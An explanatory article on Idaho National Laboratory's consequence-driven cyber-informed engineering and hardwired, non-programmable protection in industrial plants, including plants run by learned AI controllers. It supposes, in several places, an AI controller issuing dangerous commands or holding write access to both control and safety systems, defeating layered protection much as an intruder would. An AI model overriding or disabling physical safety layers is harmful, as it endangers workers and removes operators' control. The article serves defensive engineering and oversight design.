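# Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering and non-programmable protection in AI-controlled plants

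## How plants are controlled and protected

Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE) is a method developed at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory for protecting industrial plants against attacks on their control computers. Engineers who use it assume that a skilled attacker will eventually get into the control system, so they change the plant itself until no software command can cause the worst physical outcomes. The method's strongest measures are non-programmable devices: spring relief valves, hardwired interlocks, and mechanical overspeed trips, which cut off a turbine's steam or fuel when the shaft turns too fast. Mechanics or wiring determine how these devices behave, so no message over a network can change it. CCE is a detailed method within cyber-informed engineering (CIE), a broader set of twelve design principles.

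The same devices are also relevant to AI-controlled plants, where the controller itself might issue a dangerous command without an intruder. Engineers disagree about how far to rely on them. Some want a last line of protection that contains no software, some trust well-built digital protection, and others would put software limits around the AI. Following this debate requires knowing how an ordinary plant stays within safe limits, which a single pressurised vessel can illustrate.

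### The control loop

Picture a steel vessel that holds gas. A compressor feeds it through an inlet valve, and equipment downstream draws the gas off. The plant runs best with 8.5 bar in the vessel. The vessel's rating is 10 bar, and far enough above that the steel may tear. (These figures, and the alarm and trip levels below, are invented for illustration.)

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on industrial control computers, describes the basic unit of control as a loop. A sensor measures the pressure. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value it tries to hold, and sends a command to the inlet valve, which lets in more gas or less. Then the sensor measures again. A cycle takes anything from milliseconds to minutes. Most controllers calculate the command with a short formula, PID (for proportional, integral,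 derivative):

command = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measured pressure, and an engineer tunes the three constants. Kp scales the response to the present error, Ki to the accumulated error, and Kd to the error's rate of change. If the pressure falls to 8.3 bar, e is 0.2 and the valve opens a little. The formula has no term for the vessel's strength, so with a setpoint of 12 bar it would drive the pressure towards 12 just as accurately.

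The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, or part of a larger distributed control system. Operators watch the process on screens and can change setpoints from there. Other loops can change setpoints too, because loops are often nested, with the output of one serving as the setpoint of the next.

*Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Lampe and Gold, 2025), lists three places where an attacker can interfere with such a loop: the inputs, the control algorithm and the outgoing commands. On the vessel, a false reading of 7 bar would make a healthy controller open the valve. Rewritten logic, or a forged command sent straight to the valve, would also open it.

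### The layers above the loop

Safety engineers do not count the control loop as protection. The British safety regulator HSE tells plants to treat failure of the loop as a possible cause of accidents, and to claim a dangerous failure rate no lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. Plants therefore have other layers of protection in case the loop fails. *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a guide from the control equipment maker ABB, lists them in the usual order: the operator, automated shutdown, a relief valve or rupture disc, passive barriers such as a dike, and finally the emergency services.

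An alarm on the vessel sounds at 9 bar. The operator has to notice it, understand it and act in time, perhaps while dozens of other alarms are sounding. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly one time in ten. A plant that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over at 9.5 bar. It has its own pressure sensor, logic solver (today usually a programmable computer) and shutoff valve, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers usually build the valve to fail safe. An electric current holds it open against a spring, so it shuts when the logic solver cuts the current or the power fails.

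The SIS protects best when it shares nothing with the control system. Historically, it had no network connection to any other system. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two systems communicate or merge them in one product, which gives operators better information. NIST also warns that a sophisticated attacker who breaks into a combined system could reach both. The vessel would then lose two layers of protection to one intrusion, leaving only the devices at 10 bar.

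### Devices that act without instructions

In a spring relief valve, a spring presses a disc down onto the mouth of a nozzle while gas pushes up from below. Suppose the mouth has an area of 5 square centimetres and the spring presses with 500 newtons. At 8.5 bar the gas pushes with 425 newtons and the valve stays closed. At 10 bar, the set pressure, the forces balance. Above that, the disc lifts and gas escapes until the pressure has dropped enough for the spring to close the valve again. The working pressure is typically 80 to 90% of the set pressure, according to *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg* (Bukowski, Goble and colleagues, 2014), a study of such valves at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. This margin keeps the valve from leaking during normal operation. The valve must also be large enough to release gas as fast as the compressor can push it in, or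 the pressure will keep rising.

A rupture disc is even simpler. It is a thin membrane that covers an outlet and bursts at a chosen pressure. Once burst, it stays open, so the vessel empties and someone has to fit a new disc before the plant can restart.

The hardwired interlock needs electricity but no program. When the pressure reaches, say, 9.7 bar, the gas pushes a diaphragm inside a pressure switch far enough to open an electrical contact. This cuts the current that holds the inlet valve open, and a spring shuts the valve. HSE distinguishes a trip, which acts once the process has left its safe limits and normally stays tripped until someone resets it, from an interlock proper, which blocks a dangerous action and releases when the condition clears. The circuit on the vessel does some of each, because it closes the valve and keeps any command from reopening it while the pressure stays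 high.

### Degrees of programmability

The equipment that controls and protects a plant ranges from springs to networked computers, and the word "digital" is too broad to capture the differences. A device's security depends on how someone could change its behaviour, and from where.

| Kind of device | Example on the vessel | What network access opens up | What physical access opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
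| Purely mechanical | Relief valve, rupture disc | No setting to change; an attacker can only push the pressure up to it | Tightening the spring, blocking the pipe, removing the device |
| Relays and analog electronics | Pressure switch in the inlet valve's circuit | No setting to change, if the signal reaching it is equally fixed | Bridging the contact with a wire, turning the adjustment screw |
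| Fixed digital logic | Trip module with factory-set logic and manual switches for its threshold | False inputs, if they arrive over a network; the logic stays as it is | Moving the switches, swapping the module |
| Configurable "smart" instruments | Pressure transmitter with adjustable range and filtering | Changing the range, calibration or filtering | The same changes with a handheld tool |
| Networked controllers | PLC, programmable SIS logic solver | Changing the program, setpoints, trip thresholds or outputs | The same from a laptop at the cabinet, plus turning the key that locks the program |

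People tend to overlook smart instruments. An older pressure transmitter only converted pressure into a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Lampe and Gold point out that its modern replacement may have adjustable ranges, digital calibration and a network connection. Suppose the vessel's transmitter covers 0 to 16 bar, and someone changes its range to 0 to 20 without updating the SIS. A true pressure of 10 bar now produces 12 milliamps, which the SIS reads as 8 bar. The shutdown due at 9.5 bar would not happen until nearly 11.9. A relay that took its signal from the same transmitter would be late by the same amount, so a protective chain can be altered if any part of it can. The relief valve, which responds directly to the gas pressure, would still open at 10 bar.

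HSE worried about changes to instrument settings long before attackers were a concern, because maintenance staff can re-range an instrument by accident. One of its remedies is to use smart instruments with an analog output and no remote setting. Lampe and Gold similarly suggest choosing motor drives whose settings depend on small manual switches on the device, though they concede that this is not foolproof. For controllers, NIST advises keeping the physical key in the "Run" position except while an engineer is programming.

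Every row of the table has an entry in the last column, and people defeat safeguards by hand without any hostile intent. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described an accident at a plant where a slurry tended to solidify unless steam pressure kept it moving. At the time, the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they had leaked after earlier openings. The accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. The three layers used quite different technology, but all were out of action because of a habit of keeping production going. A saboteur does, however, have to stand at a mechanical valve with a tool to disable it, while a network intruder can alter many instruments from another country.

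### Demands, proof tests and the chance of failure

A demand is an occasion when a protective device is needed, such as when the vessel reaches 10 bar and the relief valve has to open. The valve may stay closed for years between demands, and a valve that has stuck shut looks the same as a working one. A leak is a nuisance but usually a safe failure. Sticking shut is dangerous, and only a proof test reveals it. For example, technicians may take the valve to a bench and raise the pressure until it opens.

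Testing also has gaps. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists parts that nobody can test while the plant is running and parts that a test would destroy. Testing a rupture disc, for example, would destroy it.

The standard measure of a standby device is PFDavg, the average probability that it fails when a demand arrives. If dangerous failures strike at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that the device has already failed grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, T years later. The average over the interval is half of that:

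PFDavg ≈ ½ × λ × T

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* calculates the effect of partial tests on a shutoff valve with an illustrative failure rate of 0.016 a year. With only a full test every four years, the valve's average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is ½ × 0.016 × 4 = 0.032, or about one failure in 31 demands. If the plant also moves the valve part of the way every three months, it detects failures with a combined rate of 0.009 a year, and PFDavg drops to 0.015. Moving the valve every hour would hardly reduce this further, because the failures that stay hidden until the four-year test contribute 0.014.

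International standards sort safety functions into bands of PFDavg, the safety integrity levels (SIL):

| Level | PFDavg | Fails at most about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 demand in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 demand in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 demand in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 demand in 10,000 |

HSE's valve falls in the SIL 1 band with or without the partial tests. A full test every year would lower its probability of failure on demand to 0.008, which is in the SIL 2 band.

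That last figure may flatter the valve. The short formula holds only if every device works on the day of installation and maintenance is perfect from then on, and Bukowski and colleagues argue that plants relying on it probably get "a very false sense of safety". Their correction adds the probability P that a device is stuck from the start or fails very early:

PFDavg ≈ P + ½ × (1 − P) × λ × T

If one valve in a hundred were already stuck when installed, the yearly-tested valve would have a PFDavg of about 0.018 and drop back to SIL 1. Testing it more often after installation could not bring the PFDavg below 0.01.

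Engineers then multiply the demand rate by each layer's probability of failure to estimate how often a hazardous event will occur. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a drum in a gas flare system, where an instrumented function opens a valve at high pressure and a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. The accepted rate is one hazardous event in 10,000 years. If there are two demands a year and the mechanical device fails once in a hundred demands, the instrumented function needs a PFDavg of 0.005, because 2 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0001 events a year. At twenty demands a year, it would need a PFDavg ten times lower, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A controller that brings the process to its limits more often therefore reduces the safety margin, even if every protective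 device works as well as before.

The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently and that demands arrive by chance. An intruder can break both assumptions. One who controls the loop on the vessel can create a demand at will, and also disabling the SIS raises its probability of failure to 1. For each attempt, the product is then the relief device's PFDavg.

### Where a learned controller fits

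An engineer can read a PID formula and see how it will respond to an error. A learned controller is a policy, often a neural network, trained on data or simulation. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards actions that score well. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, find such controllers at two levels. One kind writes setpoints for the conventional loops beneath it. For example, it might set the vessel pressure to 8.7 bar when electricity is cheap, and the PID controller would then bring the vessel to that pressure. The other kind works in the loop itself, beside the PID controller or in its place. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to control a chemical reactor by choosing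 a valve opening between 0 and 1. The agent's score depends on how far the valve is open and how far the reactant concentration in the reactor strays from a reference value, with no separate term for a temperature or pressure limit. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes an approach between these two, in which the policy adjusts the operating recipe and the PID constants but leaves their structure unchanged. Bloor and colleagues acknowledge that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee a stable loop, and they recommend combining it with established control methods.

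Regulators are wary of AI that controls a plant directly. HSE, in older guidance, calls learning systems in direct control "novel" and wants a proper risk assessment before they are used. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. It advises plants to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, and to keep a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

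## The Idaho method for designing out the worst cyber consequences

Idaho National Laboratory started work on CCE in 2016 with $300,000 in seed money. Its researchers had spent years finding and closing weaknesses in the computers behind the US energy supply, according to the laboratory's own history of the method, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025). They concluded that nobody could ever patch every weakness, and began looking for a physical way to limit the damage once an attack got through. The federal departments of Energy and Homeland Security encouraged them to try the idea on a real company, and the electric utility Florida Power and Light became the first test case.

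In *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, their book on CCE, Bochman and Freeman assume that attackers are already inside, have studied the plant unnoticed and have taken over the accounts of trusted operators. They add that nobody has managed to define a fully secure computer, let alone a fully secure organisation, so auditors can only grade a company's security habits. A company with top grades may still lose control of its equipment.

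### Twelve principles and one procedure

The wider set of principles, CIE, took shape at the laboratory in the same years. Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues (2017) set it out in a report titled *Cyber-Informed Engineering*, and in 2022 the Department of Energy made it the subject of a national strategy. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* followed in 2023. It consists of questions for engineers to ask at each stage of a system's life, from concept to retirement, and deliberately offers no step-by-step procedure. Culler, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States*, attach one question to each principle. In paraphrase:

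| Principle | What engineers have to work out |
|---|---|
| 1. Consequence-focused design | Which functions the system must keep up, and which outcomes it must prevent |
| 2. Engineered controls | Which controls would close off routes of attack or reduce the damage |
| 3. Secure information architecture | How to prevent unwanted changes to important data |
| 4. Design simplification | Which features the critical functions could do without |
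| 5. Layered defences | Which combination of defences is best |
| 6. Active defence | How to prepare in advance to defend the system |
| 7. Interdependency evaluation | Where the system can harm others, or others can harm it |
| 8. Digital asset awareness | Where the digital devices are, what they can do, and what everyone assumes about them |
| 9. Cyber-secure supply chain controls | How to make sure suppliers deliver the security the system needs |
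| 10. Planned resilience | How to keep going even if the feared failure happens |
| 11. Engineering information control | How to keep knowledge of the system out of the wrong hands |
| 12. Organisational culture | How to bring everyone's behaviour into line with the security goals |

An engineer can ask these questions about a single pump while it is still being designed. CCE is a larger effort, in which a team of engineers and security specialists works through an organisation's worst possible outcomes in four phases. Sam Chanoski of Idaho National Laboratory told the trade magazine Control Global, in *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively*, that CCE was the first working version of the CIE principles to come into widespread use.

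### Phase 1: choosing the worst events

The team begins with three assumptions about the attacker, which Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020) list in *CCE Phase 1*. The attacker has physical and digital access, including every password; understands the critical equipment and the process; and has whatever equipment, tools and engineering expertise the attack requires. The quality of the company's firewalls therefore doesn't affect which events go on the list. An AI that runs the plant would have that access from its first day.

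Next, managers set a threshold for how severe an event must be to be considered, because they know best what loss their organisation could survive. The team combines this threshold with a list of the systems under review. An electric utility, for example, might consider any outage in its transmission system that costs more than $1 million to repair. The team then collects events that would cross the threshold. It includes past accidents, human errors and natural disasters, because an attacker might be able to reproduce their effects, and removes any event that a cyberattack could not cause.

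Freeman and colleagues suggest looking in three places. One is a chokepoint, such as a gas pipeline that supplies several power stations. Another is equipment that an organisation has installed everywhere. A utility that buys all its substation controllers from one manufacturer makes its field staff's work simpler, but one piece of malicious code could then disable every controller, and the utility may not have enough people to replace them. The last is automation that reacts faster than any person could, since operators cannot take over its work by hand.

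To rank the events, the team rates each one 0, 1, 3 or 5 (none, low, medium or high) on six criteria. For duration, an outage is low if service returns within a day and high if it lasts five days or more. Cost is high if the event could bankrupt the organisation. Each criterion also has a weight from 1 to 3, and the severity score is the share of the maximum possible points:

severity = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ (sum of weight × 5) × 100

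Idaho's worked example is a steam turbine failure. The turbine's shaft turns on a film of oil, which pumps must keep supplying until the shaft coasts to a stop. During commissioning of a new power plant, a power interruption knocked out the control system. The turbine tripped, and neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started. The turbine lost all its oil as it ran down, which wrecked the bearings, rotor, seals and blades. Repairs cost $12 million, and the owner lost another $30 million in income. No attacker was involved, but the team scored the failure as an event that a cyberattack might also cause.

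| Criterion | Weight | Rating | Points | The team's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 | The utility could supply its customers by other means |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 | Recovery probably took more than a month |
| Breadth of attack | 3 | 3 | 9 | Several systems could have been involved, and other plants might be open to the same event |
| Confidence in system integrity | 2 | 3 | 6 | Managers would have to treat the system as compromised until an investigation cleared it |
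| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 | Some risk to people on site |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 | A $42 million loss, with several years of financial recovery |
| Total | | | 38 | Out of a possible 70 |

The severity score is 38 ÷ 70, or 54%, which looks more exact than it is. If the team had rated the affected area medium instead of low, the total would have risen by six points and the score to 63%. Freeman and colleagues expect members to disagree, and tell the team to discuss outliers and record its reasons. If information is missing, the team can drop a criterion, although each omission makes the score less valid. Without breadth of attack, for instance, the turbine scores 29 out of 55, or 53%. Freeman and colleagues also let the team change the weights if all the events get similar scores. That is practical, but a team that changes weights after seeing the scores can easily steer the ranking towards what it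 expected.

The weights matter even more outside the electricity sector, whose experts chose them. Suppose the pressure vessel from the previous section burst and killed several workers without interrupting the power supply. The top safety rating would contribute 10 points out of 70, or 14%. Raising the safety weight to 3 would increase that share to only 20%. A deadly explosion could therefore rank below a long blackout unless a chemical plant wrote its own criteria, as Freeman and colleagues recommend.

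Phase 1 ends with a short list of high-consequence events. The team takes it to the organisation's leaders, who have to agree with it and commit people and money to the remaining work.

### Ranking without likelihood

The score does not measure how likely an attack is. Safety engineers normally weigh severity together with frequency, which they can estimate from records for valves and pumps. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, explain why attacks are different. An ordinary analysis may discard a scenario because it needs several independent failures at once, but an intruder can cause them all together. Data on attacks is also scarce, and attackers change their methods, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor predictor of future ones.

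Wright and colleagues therefore propose to use failure probabilities only for safeguards that an attacker cannot reach through any digital pathway. Every other safeguard gets "no or low credit", even if nobody has yet tampered with it.

Leaving out likelihood also makes the ranking last longer. *Security modelling for cyber-physical systems* (2024), an academic review, warns that threat models go out of date as attackers develop new techniques. A turbine that coasts to a stop without oil is ruined however an attacker stopped the pumps, so the event can stay on the list as attack methods change.

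However, the score does not help an organisation decide how much to spend. A board choosing between a flood wall and a set of hardwired interlocks needs some estimate of how often each would be useful. The score also does not distinguish an event that would take a foreign intelligence service years to prepare from one that an angry contractor could cause in an afternoon. CCE does consider likelihood later, in Phase 4, where Freeman and colleagues suggest prioritising attacks that resemble known ones and attacks that look easy. This order makes sense because nobody can dismiss a catastrophic event as improbable before engineers have looked for a cheap fix. But if the fix is expensive, CCE gives the board little help in deciding whether to pay for it.

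### Phase 2: tracing what the event depends on

In Phase 2, the team draws a simple block diagram for each event on the short list, starting with the component that would have to operate incorrectly and working backwards. For a storage tank that a pump could overfill, the diagram might show the pump, the PLC that switches it, the level sensor, the laptop used to program the PLC, and the outside firm that owns the laptop. The team then collects manuals, wiring drawings, access lists, maintenance procedures and supplier details until it understands every block. It compiles these into a System Description, which also records where each piece of information is kept and who can see it.

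The team looks for "unverified trust", meaning places where the plant relies on a device, person or company that nobody checks. Software updates are one example. In 2014, attackers in the Havex campaign altered update packages for industrial control equipment. Plant staff then carried the malicious code inside during routine maintenance, even to machines with no internet connection.

A complete System Description would be very useful to an attacker, who normally has to piece such knowledge together from fragments. Freeman and colleagues want a plan for protecting the information in place before anyone collects it, with access limited to those who need it. They consider the collection worth the risk because the weaknesses exist whether or not the owner has written them down.

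### Phase 3: seeing the plant as an attacker would

In Phase 3, the team uses the System Description to work out how an attacker could cause the event, including which devices the attacker would have to reach, what would have to happen there, and in what order. The team also lists the attacker's "critical needs", which are the information, equipment and software without which the attack would fail. It notes the easiest source for each, which is often outside the company's control, such as a supplier's public website.

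The team could never list every conceivable route. Freeman and colleagues compare the routes to the branches of a tree and advise the team to look for the trunk, where many of them meet. For example, an intruder might get to the tank's pump through a stolen password, a corrupted update or a bribed technician, but all of these routes require the pump to run while the tank is full.

The phase produces a small set of attack scenarios, with their choke points and critical needs. Security staff can monitor those needs, since unexplained interest in one obscure drawing may be an early sign of an attack. Freeman and colleagues concede that the scenarios do not cover every possibility. This is a strong reason to make changes at the physical end of the chain. A pump that cannot run when the tank is full also protects against attack routes that nobody on the team imagined, whereas blocking one corrupted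 update stops only one scenario.

### Phase 4: protection and mitigation

Once it has the scenarios, the team looks for countermeasures and presents a plan to the organisation's leaders. Freeman and colleagues sort the countermeasures into two classes. A protection makes the event impossible to cause by cyber means. A mitigation helps people detect an attack, respond to it or recover from it, or makes the attack more expensive, but leaves the event possible. The team considers protections first and uses mitigations where a protection is unavailable or undesirable for other reasons.

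Their example of a protection is a separate float switch inside the storage tank. The PLC still controls the pump, but when the liquid lifts the float far enough, the switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply. The pump then stays off even if an attacker who controls the PLC commands it to run.

This depends on the float doing its own sensing and not sharing the PLC's level sensor. The switch must also break the power circuit itself, because a compromised program could ignore a signal sent to the PLC. If liquid can enter the tank through a second line, that line needs its own switch.

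Even then, "impossible" means only that software cannot defeat the switch, whose float can still stick. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test the switch annually, the formula from the previous section gives a PFDavg of 0.01. An attacker who tries to overfill the tank at a random moment would then succeed about once in a hundred attempts. CCE's two classes don't include this probability, so a team has to get it from the safety engineers. Cutting the power also prevents only overfilling. An attacker can still keep the pump off through the PLC, and if the process downstream cannot go without the liquid, that is a separate event on the list.

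The benefit of a mitigation is harder to determine. Freeman and colleagues describe a Ukrainian power company that found intruders in its office network months before the attacks that cut off electricity in December 2015. Its response failed to drive them out, but the company escaped the attacks. Freeman and colleagues think the trouble it caused the intruders "may have spared" it, though the attackers might also have passed it over for other reasons.

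Changes to a plant can introduce new risks, so Freeman and colleagues want a detailed cost-benefit review before any change goes ahead. The organisation may decide to do nothing. In their view, it is still better for leaders to accept a risk knowingly than to be unaware of it.

In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021), a specialist in industrial security, liked much of the method but regretted that it is "not primarily a consequence reduction methodology". For more than two years, CCE's promoters had told owners that a skilled attacker would gain control of their systems whatever they did. If that is right, better detection and tighter networks are weak answers, and the obvious course is to reduce the consequences. The Idaho documents do put protections first, but this criticism seems fair, because three of the four phases are spent selecting events and studying attacks, and an organisation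 can complete all four without installing any physical device.

### Three forms of engineered control

The 2020 documents contain little guidance on how to invent a protection, but Lampe and Gold describe three archetypes of engineered control, which the pressure vessel can illustrate.

*Direct replacement* substitutes a physical mechanism for part of the digital control loop. The vessel's owner could replace the inlet valve's PLC with a self-acting regulator, in which the gas pressure pushes the valve towards closed. An attacker could not command the regulator over the network. However, the owner could no longer adjust the pressure remotely, and neither could an AI that was supposed to vary it with the price of electricity.

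*Redundancy* keeps the digital loop and adds physical logic beside it. The two can be joined by a logical AND, as in the vessel's hardwired interlock, where the PLC and the pressure switch must both allow the inlet valve to open. However, a faulty switch will sometimes stop production unnecessarily. Alternatively, a physical mechanism can take over when the digital one fails.

*Boundary* mechanisms leave normal operation alone and act at a physical threshold, as a backup to the limits engineers set in software. The relief valve at 10 bar and the float switch are examples. For a plant with a learned controller, these are the least intrusive of the three types, because they don't restrict the controller inside the boundary.

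Lampe and Gold admit that engineered controls scale poorly, since engineers often design them for one specific situation. A company can send a software patch to a thousand pumps overnight, but it must install a thousand float switches individually, in tanks that may differ in shape, contents and safe level. However, float switches run no code, so malicious code can't spread across them. Phase 1 treats identical equipment across many sites as an attractive target because one piece of malicious code works on all of it.

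The term "engineered control" can also include software. Lampe and Gold apply it to control programs that resist false inputs, for example by comparing three sensors and going with the majority. They acknowledge that an attacker who can change the program itself, perhaps through a supplier, can defeat such a measure. An owner who reports "engineered controls" may therefore have a relief valve or more software, and these deserve very different amounts of confidence.

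Idaho National Laboratory has begun to collect examples of engineered controls so that engineers don't have to start from scratch each time. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report the laboratory published in September 2025, introduces a database of these controls and explains how to fit them into a design. The laboratory released the data in January 2026 as the *Engineering Controls Database*, which it describes as covering controls at both "the physical and algorithmic levels". The database can help engineers find a suitable control faster, but they still have to adapt it to their plant, for example by sizing a valve or wiring a switch.

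### The track record up to 2026

Most of the evidence that CCE works comes from the laboratory that sells it. Oberhaus reports more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018, licences to 11 commercial companies, and more than 35 "training and security engagements" with large utilities and defence sites. These figures show that organisations want the method, but not how many of the engagements led to a change in a plant.

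Oberhaus also describes two cases. At Florida Power and Light, the researchers planned an attack on the utility's system and then identified engineering solutions that would keep it from spreading through the whole network. He says the trial succeeded and fundamentally changed how the company ran its digital systems, but he gives no measurements. In the other case, a large natural gas company wanted to know how an attacker could cut the gas supply enough to affect power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

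That result is useful because a company can properly protect a handful of stations, but it comes from only the first three phases. According to Oberhaus, the company can now concentrate its security efforts on those stations. He doesn't mention any compressor that received a mechanical trip or a hardwired limit, which is the pattern Peterson complained about.

There is more evidence of adoption for the wider CIE programme. The Department of Energy's *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) reports that five utilities were applying the principles to real projects, and that the CIE community had 305 members from 164 organisations. Researchers also worked with a cooperative utility on dozens of new microgrids, small local power networks that can run on their own. The risks differed from site to site, so the team built a software tool to speed up the analysis, which partly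 addresses the problem of scale.

Public funders have started to favour such designs. A guide by Culler and colleagues offers US states a scheme for scoring grant applications, with one to three points for each of the twelve principles. For engineered controls, a project earns one point if it relies on digital protection alone and three if it has manual overrides or fail-safes for every critical function. Idaho's drinking-water grants already give bonus points for CIE. The guide also describes an exercise called "Day Without Automation", in which a utility imagines 24 hours without digital controls or sensors and works out what would still function.

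Standards bodies have moved more slowly. By late 2024, a working group was writing CIE ideas into a profile of ISA/IEC 62443, the main international standards series for industrial security. In May 2026, Lampe (2026) was still making the case for CIE to NIST in *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*. He discussed the definition of an engineering control and a gap in NIST's families of security controls, which suggests that CIE did not yet have a settled place in the standard catalogue.

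Support for CCE from outside Idaho is mostly in principle. *Security modelling for cyber-physical systems* calls a consequence-driven and cyber-informed approach "vital" for systems that link computers to physical processes, but it bases that conclusion on reading the literature, not on testing CCE.

Idaho also has not settled how CCE compares with other methods. Wright and colleagues examined six established hazard analysis methods and checked which of the twelve CIE principles each one covers. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and the conditions that lead to them, covers the most, with seven. The others cover five or six, and none deals with supply chains or organisational culture. The comparison helps show what an existing hazard study may overlook, but it cannot fairly rank these methods against CIE, because most of the researchers work at Idaho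 and the principles are Idaho's own, so CIE scores twelve by definition. It was also done entirely on paper. A practical trial would have separate teams study the same plant, one using CCE and another using, for example, Security PHA Review, which starts from the plant's existing hazard study. It would then compare the dangers they found, the changes they proposed and the cost.

It would take far too long to learn from attacks whether CCE works. If each site faced a destructive attack once in a thousand years on average, 35 sites would have an 84% chance of getting through five years unharmed even if CCE did nothing. Idaho could publish more informative figures much sooner, such as the share of high-consequence events that ended with a protection instead of a mitigation, what each protection cost, and how many were still in place and passing their tests several years later. Oberhaus gives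 none of these figures.

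## The case for a last line that no software can command

The argument for a last line without software does not depend on CCE's thin record of results. Engineers who make this argument start from a calculation that chemical plants already use to decide how much protection they need, and point out that an attack violates one of its assumptions. They include Idaho's CIE team, Edward Marszal and James McGlone of the safety consultancy Kenexis, and Mark Duck, an industrial security specialist at Shell. Marszal states the position most boldly in the slide presentation *Security PHA Review*: "Well designed plants do not need cybersecurity to prevent catastrophic loss of containment." Loss of containment means that a vessel or pipe breaks open and releases its contents.

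Plants handled flammable and toxic materials long before they had computers, and engineers developed many of today's safeguards in that period. Marszal (2016), in *Security process hazard analysis review*, says these safeguards are why cyberattacks rarely damage plants physically. That may be right, but it may also be that few capable attackers have tried. The argument from independence is stronger because it doesn't rely on the history of attacks.

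### What one intruder does to the multiplication

In layer of protection analysis, engineers multiply the demand rate by each layer's PFDavg, as in the flare drum example, to decide whether a hazard needs another safeguard.

Suppose the control loop on the pressure vessel fails dangerously once in ten years. The operator fails to respond correctly to an on-screen alarm one time in ten, and the SIS fails one time in a hundred. Both layers depend on programmable equipment. The vessel should burst about once in 10,000 years, since 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. To lower that figure, the company can add a third layer, and the choice of layer matters a great deal once an intruder is involved.

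| Layers on the vessel | Chance that all fail on a demand, random faults only | Same chance if one intruder controls all the programmable equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (0.1) and SIS (0.01) | 0.001 | 1 |
| The same, plus a second programmable shutdown (0.01) | 0.00001 | 1 |
| The same, plus a relief valve (0.01) | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

An ordinary analysis gives the same score to the design with a second shutdown system and the design with a relief valve. Against the intruder, the second shutdown system adds no protection, while the relief valve still stops 99 attempts in 100. The intruder could also be a learned controller with permission to write to both the control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS).

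The assumption of independence also affects which accidents engineers study. Wright and colleagues, who object to discarding multi-failure scenarios, add that teams may overlook scenarios in which a very dependable safeguard fails, especially a passive one. They found that all six hazard analysis methods they reviewed assume that safety controls work and that nobody can alter them. Overlooking scenarios can weaken even a mechanical device. If two compressors feed the vessel through separate valves, and the original team dismissed the possibility that both valves would stick fully open together, it may have chosen a relief valve that can handle only one compressor. If an intruder opened both feed valves, the relief valve would work perfectly but be too small.

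One intruder can reach several layers in ordinary ways. The 2023 conference paper *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* lists operator workstations that can bypass safety functions, laptops that engineers use to configure both control and safety devices, and accounts that work on both systems.

An intruder who breaks into the control system does not always gain the safety instrumented system (SIS) as well. In *Cyber LOPA*, Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) analyze cases where breaching one system makes breaching the other possible but not certain. They used a testbed at Qatar University that connects a simulated chemical reactor to a full industrial control system, with a data link between control and safety. They put the probability of a successful direct attack on the control system at 0.033, and the probability that an attacker who already held the SIS would cross the link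 into the control system at 0.28.

If crossing in the other direction is equally easy and the SIS has no other entrance, the probability of losing both systems is 0.033 × 0.28, or about 0.0093. An engineer who treated the two losses as independent would multiply 0.033 by 0.0093 and get 0.0003, which is thirty times too low. Tantawy and his co-authors acknowledge that there are no agreed data for such probabilities and offer theirs as an illustration, so the factor of thirty may not hold in real plants. Still, assuming independence understates the probability of losing both systems wherever such a link exists and an attacker can use it.

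Their equations also show that reliable hardware can compensate for weak security only up to a point. In simplified form, if a hazard requires an SIS that fails no more than once in a thousand demands, and attackers alone would disable it more often than that, the plant would miss its target even if its hardware never failed.

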